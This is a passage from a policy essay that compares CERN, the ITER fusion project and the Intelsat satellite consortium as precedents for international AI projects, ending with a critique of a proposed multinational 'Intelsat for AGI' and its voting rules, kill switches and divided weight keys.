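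CERN may soon test how much its members are willing to pay. It wants to build the Future Circular Collider in a tunnel about 91 kilometres round, slightly longer than the Super Collider's, and has estimated the first stage at roughly 15 billion Swiss francs. A German official called the plan unaffordable in 2024. Supporters replied that China might otherwise build a similar machine first. Late in 2025 private donors, including a fund set up by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, pledged about €860 million, which is unusual for a laboratory that governments have always funded. Some critics of the collider want a CERN for AI instead. Seifert, who puts the collider's cost above $20 billion, thinks Europe should not devote its best minds to it. CERN does not expect a final decision on the collider before about 2028.

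### Members, users and outsiders

CERN's founding members had very unequal resources. Some of the larger ones had accelerators at home to train physicists on, while others could not form a single university group in nuclear physics. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) describes how, from the early 1960s, CERN trained people from these countries and lent equipment to their laboratories. This let the poorer members make some use of what they were paying for, and it gave CERN more groups to analyse its data. An AI project that gave poor countries votes but no training or compute would run into the "paradox of participation".

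CERN also worked with the Soviet Union, which was not a member. In 1967 they agreed that CERN would supply equipment for a large new accelerator at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, and that its physicists could do experiments there. The Soviet bloc had founded its own joint institute at Dubna in 1956, and Schopper says its founders modelled it on CERN. The two laboratories exchanged visitors, but there is little sign that this cooperation slowed the arms race.

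Countries outside Europe can use CERN without joining. By the late 1990s the United States sent more physicists there than any other country, although only about 30 per cent of its particle physicists worked at CERN, compared with more than 80 per cent in most member states. Access depends more on an experiment's merit than on nationality. CERN's managers have worried that this policy would collapse if rich countries used the laboratory heavily without ever paying, and when they planned the LHC they asked non-member countries for money as well as ideas.

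States outside Europe have been able to apply for full membership since 2010, according to CERN slides on governance (2017), but only Israel has joined. India and Pakistan are associate members, which pay much less than full members and have no vote. Most countries can take part in CERN's research but have no control over which machine it builds next.

Member governments can still end that participation for political reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status, as Chatham House notes in an essay on AI governance. It then let CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access, although Russians employed elsewhere could stay. CERN kept its link with the Dubna institute, despite Ukrainian objections. During the Cold War, by contrast, CERN had kept working with the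 Soviet Union even after it invaded Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

### When the physics might be worth something

The governments that founded CERN chose a field with no obvious military or commercial use, but a few years later they faced a proposal in a field that might have both kinds of use.

In 1958 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union declassified much of their research on fusion power, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. CERN's first two accelerators were finished or nearly so, and its managers feared their engineers would leave. They proposed studying fusion jointly with Euratom, a new nuclear agency of six European states, and thought the study might lead to a European centre. France and Italy were keen, but Britain was well ahead of them and its delegates did not want to help competitors catch up. Britain was also about to resume full nuclear cooperation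 with the Americans.

The British got the Council to approve only a survey, with no research or binding recommendations. The study group held useful meetings but did not recommend a common laboratory. By May 1959 CERN's leaders were advising the organization to stay out of fusion, a field with commercial and strategic significance. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, and appointed John Adams to run it. Adams had built CERN's Proton Synchrotron and chaired the study group.

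Fusion research in Europe is the nearest thing to an experiment on the CERN model. The member states were the same, and so were many of the people, but once the work looked valuable, Britain, which was in the lead, preferred to keep its advantage. Nobody yet knew which fusion machine to build, either, and the Scandinavian members worried that fusion would take money from particle physics. European countries did build a large fusion machine together two decades later, at Culham in Britain, but by then everyone understood that a commercial reactor was still far away. That timing makes Britain's wish to keep its advantage look more important.

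On 15 October 2026, CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a private French AI developer, to build what they call a Large Physics Model. They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists currently use a chain of separate programs to work out from a detector's signals which particles were present. A single model might do all of this, as well as flag unexpected signals and help design new detectors. The need is growing because an LHC upgrade due around 2030 will produce ten times as many collisions, according to CERN, which already stores about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of experimental data from the collider.

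The partnership differs greatly from a joint government AI project. The model would be a specialised scientific tool, with CERN contributing data and physics expertise and Mistral its experience of training large models. A CERN official said the results should serve the whole physics community and "be shared", but the partners have not announced who would own the weights or whether anyone could download them. Keeping the weights private would fit awkwardly with CERN's tradition of publishing.

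### What an AI project could copy

CERN's financial rules would transfer fairly easily to an AI project. Contributions tied to national income, a limit on any one country's share, and a period during which no member may leave would help any project that several governments pay for. Hoos and Irgens, two AI researchers who campaign for a European laboratory modeled on CERN, count stable long-term funding among the causes of its success. That funding was more stable than the Super Collider's, though Germany and Britain have both made CERN manage with less money. The amounts needed may be harder to match, since CERN spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic's spending commitments come to about ninety times the price of the LHC.

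Only part of CERN's division of labour would transfer to AI. An international data centre could let outside teams study how models work or use them for science, as CERN's collaborations use its beams. This would suit safety research, where many small projects can run side by side. But thousands of physicists can work on the same collisions at once, whereas one frontier training run may occupy most of a data centre for months. Somebody would have to choose which model to train, and member governments would care far more about that choice than about which particle CERN looks for.

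An international AI lab would find it harder to attract staff than CERN does. A physicist who wants to work with the highest energies has to go to CERN, because no company owns a bigger accelerator, but an AI researcher can join a company that has more compute than the lab and pays in shares.

An AI project could not follow the LHC's timetable either. The LHC was still the best collider in the world when it started, fifteen years after approval. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling at its recent rate, an AI model designed to a fixed standard would be obsolete well before fifteen years had passed. An AI laboratory need not take that long, because chips are quicker to buy than a collider is to build. But its council would have to approve new spending every year or two, and approving the LHC alone took CERN most of 1994.

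CERN's rules on weapons and publication would transfer worst to AI, although they are the part of CERN that people most admire. In particle physics, the two rules support each other. CERN can publish everything because an army gains almost nothing from knowing the mass of the Higgs boson, and publication reassures governments that nobody is doing secret military work. The two rules would conflict for a frontier model. If the laboratory published the weights, any army could use them, whatever the treaty said. If it kept them secret, members would have to trust each other not to copy them, and outsiders could no longer check that the work was peaceful.

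## ITER

ITER, the fusion project at Cadarache in southern France, has the United States, Russia and China as members, along with the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India. Most of CERN's members, by contrast, are European states that trust one another. ITER is the nearest precedent for an AI project that includes both the United States and China.

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that its atomic nuclei fuse. Its main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of heat from fusion for 400 seconds at a time, using 50 megawatts to heat the gas. It will not generate electricity, which its members leave to later reactors.

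### From Geneva to Paris

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan lectured Gorbachev on Soviet aggression and Gorbachev attacked Reagan's missile defence plans, according to Scientific American's *The Problems with ITER and the Fading Dream of Fusion Energy*. Fusion was one of the few subjects they could agree on, and their joint statement called for wide international cooperation on it. It was a fairly safe choice because Soviet physicists had invented the tokamak, the two countries had been sharing fusion research since 1958, and nobody expected a power station soon.

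The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom, which represents the EU in the project, began designing a reactor together. By the mid-1990s, the reactor was expected to cost about $10 billion. Congress cut off US funding, and the United States left in 1999. In 2001 the others finished the design for a smaller reactor that would cost about half as much. The United States then came back, and China, South Korea and India joined.

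France and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and the argument lasted until June 2005, when Japan gave way in return for concessions. According to the European Commission, Euratom agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, accept extra Japanese staff, and give Japanese suppliers some of Europe's work, worth about 10 per cent of the construction cost. The seven members signed the agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, twenty-one years after the Geneva summit.

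The text of the ITER agreement appears in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). ITER's Council, on which all seven members sit, must be unanimous to set the total budget, change how members share the cost, appoint the director-general or admit a new member. It can settle most other matters by weighted vote if it fails to reach consensus. Euratom, as the host, cannot leave. The other members could not leave for the first ten years, and any that leaves now still owes its full share of the construction cost.

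### Paying in parts

ITER's members contribute mostly by delivering pieces of the reactor, whereas CERN collects cash from its members and buys what it needs. Components and buildings make up roughly 90 per cent of ITER contributions. According to the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*, negotiators divided the reactor into packages and valued each one in "ITER Units of Account", an invented currency unaffected by price changes. They assigned Europe packages worth about 45.5 per cent of the total and the other six members about 9.1 per cent each.

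Each member has a domestic agency, which signs an agreement with the central ITER Organization for each package it supplies. There are about 140 of these agreements. The agency hires companies, usually in its own country, pays them in its own currency and ships the finished component to France. The central organisation writes the specifications, checks the quality and has to make the components fit together.

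A member gets credit for the agreed value of a package, whatever it costs. If a magnet is valued at 100 units and costs twice as much as expected, the member pays the difference and still gets credit for 100 units. This protects the other members from one country's overruns. It also means nobody has a single set of accounts showing ITER's total cost.

Many joint projects follow a rule of fair return, under which a member gets contracts in proportion to what it pays in. ITER takes this further than most, because members pay largely by supplying components. Governments like this because they can spend the money at home. They also wanted their companies to learn the technology in case fusion became a big industry, so they split the work on many of the most valuable components. Six members make the superconducting cable for one set of magnets, and two of them wind it into coils. When European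 engineers proposed making the reactor's whole inner wall, a Chinese official objected angrily, and China got part of the work.

### The vacuum vessel

The doughnut-shaped steel vacuum vessel is 19.4 metres across, weighs about 5,200 tonnes and is made of nine sectors. ITER Organization's *Vacuum vessel* lists four members that contribute to it. South Korea and Europe build the sectors, India makes the shielding between the double walls, and Russia makes the ports at the top.

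Europe was to build seven of the vessel's sectors and Korea two, each with its own factories and tools. A single manufacturer could have set up one production line and improved with each sector. Korea signed its agreement in November 2008 and took over two of Europe's sectors in 2016 (World Nuclear News, *Europe completes manufacture of second ITER vessel sector*). It delivered its first sector in 2020 and its fourth in November 2024. Europe's last sector reached Cadarache on 2 October 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). Under the original plan, the reactor would have been running for ten years by then.

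Some of the sectors were also the wrong shape. The manufacturer makes each sector by welding four pieces together, and steel shrinks as a weld cools. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* (Noh, 2025) explains that the manufacturer cut the outer edges before welding and did not allow for the shrinkage. The edges of neighbouring sectors therefore did not line up properly, and ITER's automatic welding tools could not work in the gaps. Early in 2022 the French nuclear regulator delayed its approval for the next stage of assembly, and ITER could not weld the vessel without that approval.

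That May, ITER lowered the first complete module into the reactor pit. The module, made up of a sector, its thermal shield and two magnets, weighed about 1,200 tonnes. A few months later, engineers confirmed that corrosion had cracked the shield's cooling pipes. They had hoped to repair the sector's edges in the pit, but they could not replace the pipes without taking the module apart, so they lifted it out. The repairs to the edges took three years and ended only in 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

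The in-kind system made problems like the welding mistake harder to deal with, though it did not cause the mistake, which a single manufacturer could also have made. An ordinary customer can order a supplier to change a part and argue about the bill later. At ITER, the supplier works for a domestic agency, which answers to a member government that sits on the Council. Bernard Bigot, a later director-general, complained in *Pull together for fusion* of an almost endless to-and-fro between the centre, the members and their suppliers, which had already cost tens of millions of euros. The slowest supplier also holds up everyone else, because the vessel needs all nine sectors to form a ring.

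Splitting the vessel's sectors between Korea and Europe did have one benefit. In Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026), the head of Europe's domestic agency said his team had used what Korea learned from building its sectors, and Europe delivered all five of its own within two years.

### How late, and how expensive

The table gives the main schedules. The costs are rough totals and do not all use the same year's prices.

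| | At the 2006 agreement | After the 2016 revision | After the 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2016 | December 2025, as a brief test | 2034, with a much more complete machine |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the main experiments | A few years after first operation | 2035 | 2039 |
| Construction cost | About €6 billion | About €20 billion | About €25 billion |

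Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* describes the 2024 revision as a delay of about a decade. That figure applies to the first operation, a test planned for 2025 that would have had little scientific value because it would have used less than 1 per cent of the full electric current in a machine that still lacked important parts. ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives shorter delays for the more important experiments, about three years for running the magnets at full energy and four for using tritium fuel. It attributes the delays to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality and overly optimistic planning.

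Money also shaped the 2016 schedule. *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost* (Science, 2016) reports that outside reviewers thought a 2025 start was feasible but would need an extra €4.6 billion, which they considered too much to hope for. The Council asked managers to keep the date anyway and find a way to stay within members' budgets, which helps explain why the machine planned for 2025 would have been so incomplete.

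ITER's total cost is uncertain because each member counts its own costs. In 2014 the US Department of Energy estimated that its 9.1 per cent share would cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. If every member paid at the same rate, ITER would cost between $43 billion and $71 billion. Some members can probably make their parts more cheaply, but this is hard to check.

The delays have also created a legal problem. The ITER agreement came into force in October 2007 and lasts 35 years, with the last five reserved for shutting the reactor down unless France accepts a shorter period. On the current schedule, ITER would start using tritium in 2039, two years after the shutdown is due to begin. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it has to decide by 2036, and any of the seven members can block the extension.

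### Who was to blame

The agreement requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. The 2013 assessment, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, was so harsh that the Council restricted who could read it. The summary leaked, and Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported its warning that "the project is in a malaise and could drift out of control".

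Madia's team called the leadership weak and urged the Council to replace the director-general, Osamu Motojima, sooner than planned. But much of what it criticised came from how members had set up the project. According to Science (2014), the Council acted only on unanimous decisions, even though the agreement allowed votes on many questions, and this had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. ITER had too many senior managers, partly because their nationalities had to match the members' contributions. When a domestic agency disagreed with the central managers, it sometimes bypassed them and used its country's Council delegates to put pressure on them. Robert Iotti, the Council's chair, admitted that "inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties".

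Motojima said that political pressure had sometimes stopped him from appointing the best people. Iotti replied that Motojima had the authority but was not always willing to resist the pressure. Both may be right, but a 2011 review had raised many of the same problems, and they persisted. It probably helped in 2014 that the American senator in charge of ITER's funding was threatening to cut it off.

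The Council accepted all the recommendations in February 2014. According to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*, Bigot took over from Motojima in March 2015, which ended Japan's hold on the job, and a new executive board brought together the central managers and the heads of the domestic agencies. Bigot also wanted to change an arrangement under which each member's deputy director-general both ran a department and represented that member.

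The reforms gave ITER a more credible schedule but did not fix its quality problems. Pietro Barabaschi, who succeeded Bigot in 2022, began further reforms to simplify management and tighten quality control. Work has gone better since then. In July 2026 ITER lowered the sixth of its nine modules into the pit, nearly half a year ahead of the 2024 schedule, although that schedule was much less ambitious than the old one.

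Some of ITER's delays come from its design and size. It is nearly ten times larger than any previous tokamak, and many of its parts had never been made before. But the earlier Joint European Torus at Culham, where a central team ordered the main parts itself, took about five years to build, from 1978 to 1983. Even allowing for that machine's smaller size and lighter regulation, the difficulty of fusion probably does not explain all of ITER's delays.

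### What the members got

ITER kept working with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That November, a ship left St Petersburg for France with a Russian-made magnet about nine metres across. In July 2024 ITER still listed Russia as a member paying the same share as China or the United States. CERN let its own agreement with Russia expire a few months later. The war did add uncertainty to ITER's schedule (Nuclear News, *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER’s fresh delays*, 2022).

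The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and replacing Russia would have meant finding someone else to make its parts. This kept the cooperation going, but there is no sign that it moderated Russia's behaviour elsewhere. Mutual dependence also gives each member a way to hold up the others. In an AI project, members could fairly easily replace a country that supplied only standard chips. The country hosting the main data centre would have much more leverage, because it could cut the power or seize the weights.

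Members also gain access to each other's technology. A member, or its supplier, owns what it invents for ITER, but the member must give the others a free licence to use it in public fusion research. It may charge them for commercial fusion use, but on terms at least as good as those it offers anyone else. These licences continue even if a member leaves. A country that pays 9.1 per cent of the cost has the same rights as Europe.

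Trade secrets that a supplier already had get more protection. ITER itself can use them to build and repair the reactor, but other members have to negotiate for access. Much of the skill needed to build something like the vacuum vessel is also hard to license, because workers learn it on the job. A Korean representative quoted in the ITER Organization's *ITER Korean Fusion Day* said Korea had gained advanced manufacturing technologies by taking part. Building these skills in each country is the best argument for dividing component manufacturing between them, despite the cost.

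An AI project would have less need to do this, since a member with a copy of the weights could use the model without having helped to build it. But under ITER's agreement, no member has to transfer technology if its own export-control laws forbid it. If an AI agreement contained the same clause, the United States could join a project with China and still refuse to give China the weights.

ITER is weaker evidence about AI than its membership suggests, because its members agreed to share a technology that was decades away from making money, and they remained free to pursue fusion on their own. China, for example, is building its own tokamak in Hefei. Governments become less willing to share fusion research when they think they might soon profit from it, as the CERN countries found in the 1950s.

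### Private fusion companies

Private companies promise to move much faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2018, is building a much smaller tokamak near Boston. It uses stronger magnets made from a superconductor that was not ready for such use when ITER's designers finished their work in 2001. The company originally hoped that by 2025 it would get more energy out of the gas than it put in, but in 2025 it was aiming for 2027. Even with several more years of delay, it would reach that goal before ITER starts using tritium.

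Private fusion companies have not yet delivered power to a grid, so their speed is still mostly unproven. They also rely on decades of government research, including work on tokamaks. But they can choose their suppliers and change their designs without asking seven governments, and they can keep the rights to their inventions. ITER's licensing rules do not cover what a company develops outside the project, so ITER's members might have to pay full price for the first commercial fusion reactors.

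## Intelsat, and the plan to copy it for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher who works with Forethought, wants a multinational AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the body that built the first worldwide satellite telephone and television network. Intelsat's members signed their first agreement in August 1964 and launched a satellite the following April, whereas ITER's members signed theirs twenty years ago and are still assembling their fusion reactor. A satellite is much easier to build, but Intelsat also divided votes, contracts and management very differently from ITER.

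### Why the United States wanted partners

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all of America's international telephone calls, told regulators that it planned its own satellite system. It favoured medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them, and expensive antennas to track them. Most of AT&T's traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and it had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

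Two days after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, John F. Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. In May he proposed a moon landing and a global satellite network. The Soviet Union was ahead in human spaceflight, but the United States led in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, officials also wanted to spread American influence in developing countries and did not want AT&T to negotiate with foreign governments alone.

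Congress therefore passed a law in 1962 to create the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. By its own account, Comsat began work in February 1963 as a privately owned corporation. Telephone companies and the public each got half the shares, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. Comsat raised $200 million from investors, as much as the negotiators expected the whole international system to cost, so the United States could have paid for the satellites alone.

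America still needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and to reserve radio frequencies, which an international body allocated, with one vote per country. A system imposed by America would also have made poor propaganda. Washington pushed for geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot because they circle at the same rate as the Earth turns. A few can cover most of the world, and their ground stations are simpler. AT&T's system would probably have carried international calls sooner, so the government accepted some delay in exchange for wider coverage.

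### The bargain of 1964

American officials met representatives of 22 European governments in Rome in February 1964. A position paper in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of diplomatic documents, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. The paper predicted that the Europeans would accept American management for the time being if they got promises about the permanent organisation.

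Comsat preferred to deal with each country separately, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together, as the State Department's lawyer reported that March (Chayes, in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*). They also disliked a Pentagon plan to share the satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military, and the Pentagon eventually built its own.

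The interim agreement gave each member votes equal to its share of the investment, which negotiators based on forecasts of telephone traffic. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists Comsat, for the United States, at 61 per cent, Britain at 8.4, and France and West Germany at 6.1 each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, which looks like a slip.) Later members could take no more than 17 per cent in all, and existing members' shares would shrink to make room, so Comsat would keep at least 50.6 per cent.

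Comsat could therefore win any ordinary vote. On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so Comsat also needed some European votes. The European members had 30.5 votes and could block a proposal if nearly all of them voted against it.

Some of these decisions became easier to pass if they were still stuck after sixty days. Comsat then needed only 8.5 extra votes, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together. The United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the talks as a counterweight to Europe. The members other than Comsat had 39 votes in total and could never pass anything against American wishes. Forethought finds that most decisions were unanimous, so members seldom tested these rules in practice.

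Intelsat's contracts worked differently from ITER's. Comsat managed the system and bought the best equipment at the best price, and had to spread work among the members only when bids were about equally good. Members could use the inventions that came out of these contracts without paying royalties. But the agreement excluded anything to do with rockets, the technology the Europeans most obviously lacked.

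Comsat had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before anyone signed the agreement, so its launch in April 1965 is weak evidence of how fast governments can build something together. Global coverage is better evidence. The agreement set a target of late 1967, and Intelsat achieved it in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That was about two years late, but only eight years after Kennedy's speech. By its tenth anniversary, Comsat was managing a network with ground stations in 49 countries.

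### The Soviet Union stays out

The United States invited the Soviet Union to talks in 1963, and the Soviets accepted in February 1964. Chayes advised waiting until June, when the negotiations with Europe would be far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". In Geneva, Soviet delegates objected that the plan gave America majority control based on telephone traffic and took little account of television. They also complained that later members would have to accept whatever terms the committee set. Tubby reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* that the Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first.

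The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. It had less need of an international network, because most of its long-distance calls were domestic. In 1971 it and its allies agreed to set up a rival, Intersputnik. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* describes an open international organisation. The text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), provided for leasing channels on members' satellites before Intersputnik moved to full commercial operation. Intersputnik remained tiny beside Intelsat, whose customers lost little from the Soviet Union's absence.

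### How the American majority ended

The 1964 interim agreement required the members to negotiate a permanent one, which they hoped would take effect by 1970. The conference opened in February 1969, the members settled the text in May 1971, and it came into force in February 1973. The interim agreement had taken about six months from the Rome meeting. The delay suited the United States because the old voting rules stayed in place until the new agreement took effect.

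The permanent agreement (United Nations, 1981) created an assembly in which each state had one vote, but the assembly's powers were mostly advisory. A board of governors ran the business with votes weighted by use of the system, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them.

JAXA's *Article IX* sets out two ways the board could pass a substantive decision. It needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes those three held. On a board of 23, twenty governors could overrule the United States even if it held 40 per cent of the votes. With that share, the United States would need three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. Management of the satellites also passed from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff, in a transition that lasted until 1979.

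The United States still controlled the rockets that Europeans expected to use to launch their own regional satellites. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, written in January 1971, the State Department refused to promise a launch unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members backed the satellite. Johnson saw almost no chance of such a majority if the United States objected. He also hoped that Europe would give up developing its own launcher. Europe kept going, and its Ariane rocket first flew in 1979. The United States kept control of launches, a scarce input, for longer than it controlled the votes, but using that control gave others a reason to find a substitute.

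Domestic and regional satellites took business from Intelsat in the 1970s and 1980s, as did undersea fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it lost income in poor ones too. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to support cheap service for developing countries. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. In 2024 the Luxembourg company SES agreed to buy it for $3.1 billion, and American regulators were reviewing the sale that October (Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024)).

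### MacAskill's version

In a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding states. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, make equipment or components that the chip industry depends on. Taiwan makes most advanced chips but is not a founder, because MacAskill wants to keep it possible for China to join. China, Taiwan and any other government could join later by buying equity. Very large companies could do the same, but would get no votes.

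The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The project would own the results. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to let it check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change this threshold as algorithms improved.

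Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding states. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres if one government tried to seize them. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

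Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the same note, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a polynomial curve of degree five. The project would choose such a curve whose height at zero was the secret key, then give each founder a different point elsewhere on it. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Five would learn nothing about the key, because curves through their five points could have any height at zero.

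Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they did not attack members or train frontier models without permission. They would get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10 per cent of equity reserved for them. Half of that equity would be divided equally and half by population. If the project were worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first trades, and about 185 countries qualified, even the smallest would hold roughly $540 million of equity. India would hold about $20 billion. Countries that broke the rules would get nothing and could not trade in AI with the members.

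### Who could pass or block what

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, later members up to 23 per cent, and countries in good standing the remaining 10 per cent. An ordinary decision would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block one alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

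How hard that is depends on which shares carry votes. Companies' shares do not, and the note is unclear about whether the 10 per cent reserved for outsiders does. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

| Who votes in favour of a major decision | Only founders have votes | Later member governments also hold 23% | All equity carries votes |
|---|---|---|---|
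| The United States alone | 78%, fails: one founder | 58%, fails | 52%, fails |
| The United States and five other founders | 92%, passes | 68%, passes | 61%, fails |
| All nine founders | 100%, passes | 74%, passes | 67%, passes |
| The United States and every non-founder with votes | Not applicable | 83%, fails: one founder | 85%, fails: one founder |
| Everyone except the United States | 22%, fails | 42%, fails | 48%, fails |

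The smaller founders would get most of their power from votes being counted by state. Their 15 per cent of the equity could not block anything by itself, but any four of them could stop a major decision by voting against it, because only five founders would then be in favour. The United States would have a veto in every case.

MacAskill's draft treaty, in an appendix to the note, omits the requirement for six founders, so a decision needs only two-thirds of the votes. While only the founders had votes, the United States would hold 78 per cent of them and could make every decision alone. It would lose that power only after other governments had bought more than 11 per cent of the equity. Even then, it could reach two-thirds with newcomers' votes and without its original partners. The omission may be an oversight, but any government thinking of joining should insist on correcting it.

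The draft counts these as major decisions: choosing the company, limiting the goals and values built into the AI, deploying a model, releasing weights, changing the treaty and enforcing its rules. Forethought's summary of the wider series describes the central idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. Budgets and starting or pausing a training run are not on the list, so they would be ordinary decisions unless they were covered by a safety policy that the members had approved by a two-thirds majority. Intelsat's members had at least a limited say over budgets. MacAskill wants one large project mainly because it could pause, but by default the United States alone would decide whether it did.

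Enforcement counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself. The other founders would then have to rely on the kill switches and the divided key.

### The alternatives, and a possible world government

MacAskill compares his project with three others.

| Alternative | What an international project would do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limit the power of any one country; share benefits more widely; perhaps gain a longer lead by pooling resources | Move slowly because of bureaucracy; keep secrets less well |
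| Regulated private companies | Reduce racing if it has a monopoly; protect the weights better | Concentrate power; produce fewer new ideas |
| A project led by the United Nations | Be easier to set up; give fewer concessions to authoritarian states; avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Have less legitimacy; leave out China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

He tentatively prefers his own plan, partly because of a scenario that he and his colleagues describe in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the AI follows when its written principles are unclear, and who may change those principles. The obvious choice is the project's own board. If an intelligence explosion then produced superintelligence within months, the board would in effect govern the world, whether or not the project's founders had intended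 that, because it would control systems that could run most of the economy, design new weapons and stop anyone else from catching up.

On this view, people should design an AGI project as if it might become a government. Forethought thinks a company is poorly suited to that role, since corporate boards weren't designed to hold political power, and the government of the company's home country would probably seize the company anyway. Several governments are safer than one because the rest can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. Forethought also wants each country's votes to be fixed, since with one vote per person a country could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens.

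Forethought's case for leaving out most of the world is weaker. It argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people multiplies the number represented by more than a hundred million, while then including all 8 billion multiplies it by a few dozen at most. Those ratios are correct, but in absolute numbers the second step adds billions of people and the first only hundreds of millions. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in likely member countries. This gives some reason to be wary of including every government, though 31 per cent is also worrying.

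The scenario depends on a fast and concentrated intelligence explosion. If several companies reached AGI within months of each other and progress then slowed, no board would rule the world, and MacAskill's project would mostly be a large, unfamiliar bureaucracy. He says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed itself up only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to keep AI under control. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

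### Why Washington might join

The financial argument is the easiest to quantify. If the reserved 10 per cent is free and everyone else pays in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about 58 per cent of the cost, saving roughly $420 billion on a trillion-dollar training run. But American companies already raise huge sums from investors at home and abroad without giving any foreign government a vote.

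Chips give the allies more leverage than they had in 1964. Europe considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised it lacked the technology. Today only ASML, a Dutch company, can make the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that the Netherlands and other suppliers could threaten to withhold such equipment, or to sell it to China, unless Washington shared control. The threat would hurt them too, because ASML depends on American parts and the countries depend on American military protection. Their best chance would be to agree on joint terms before talking to Washington, as the Europeans did.

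The satellite negotiations are encouraging in one respect, because the United States chose to share a technology it could have kept. It did so to win over developing countries, which needed ground stations before they could use the network. American AI companies already sell their models to most of the world over the internet, so Washington has less to gain by sharing ownership. The Trump administration also says it fears that somebody else will build AGI first, and a treaty that needs eight other governments to sign would probably slow the United States down.

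American companies would also have to accept it. In 1962 Congress gave the telephone companies half of Comsat, and no satellite company had a large business to lose. Anthropic's shareholders have paid for the right to profit from its future models, which under this plan would belong to the project. The company might win a development contract and could buy some equity, but these might be worth less than what it gave up. Congress would probably have to compensate the companies that lost out, and MacAskill's figures don't include that cost.

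### Could kill switches hold a superpower to its word?

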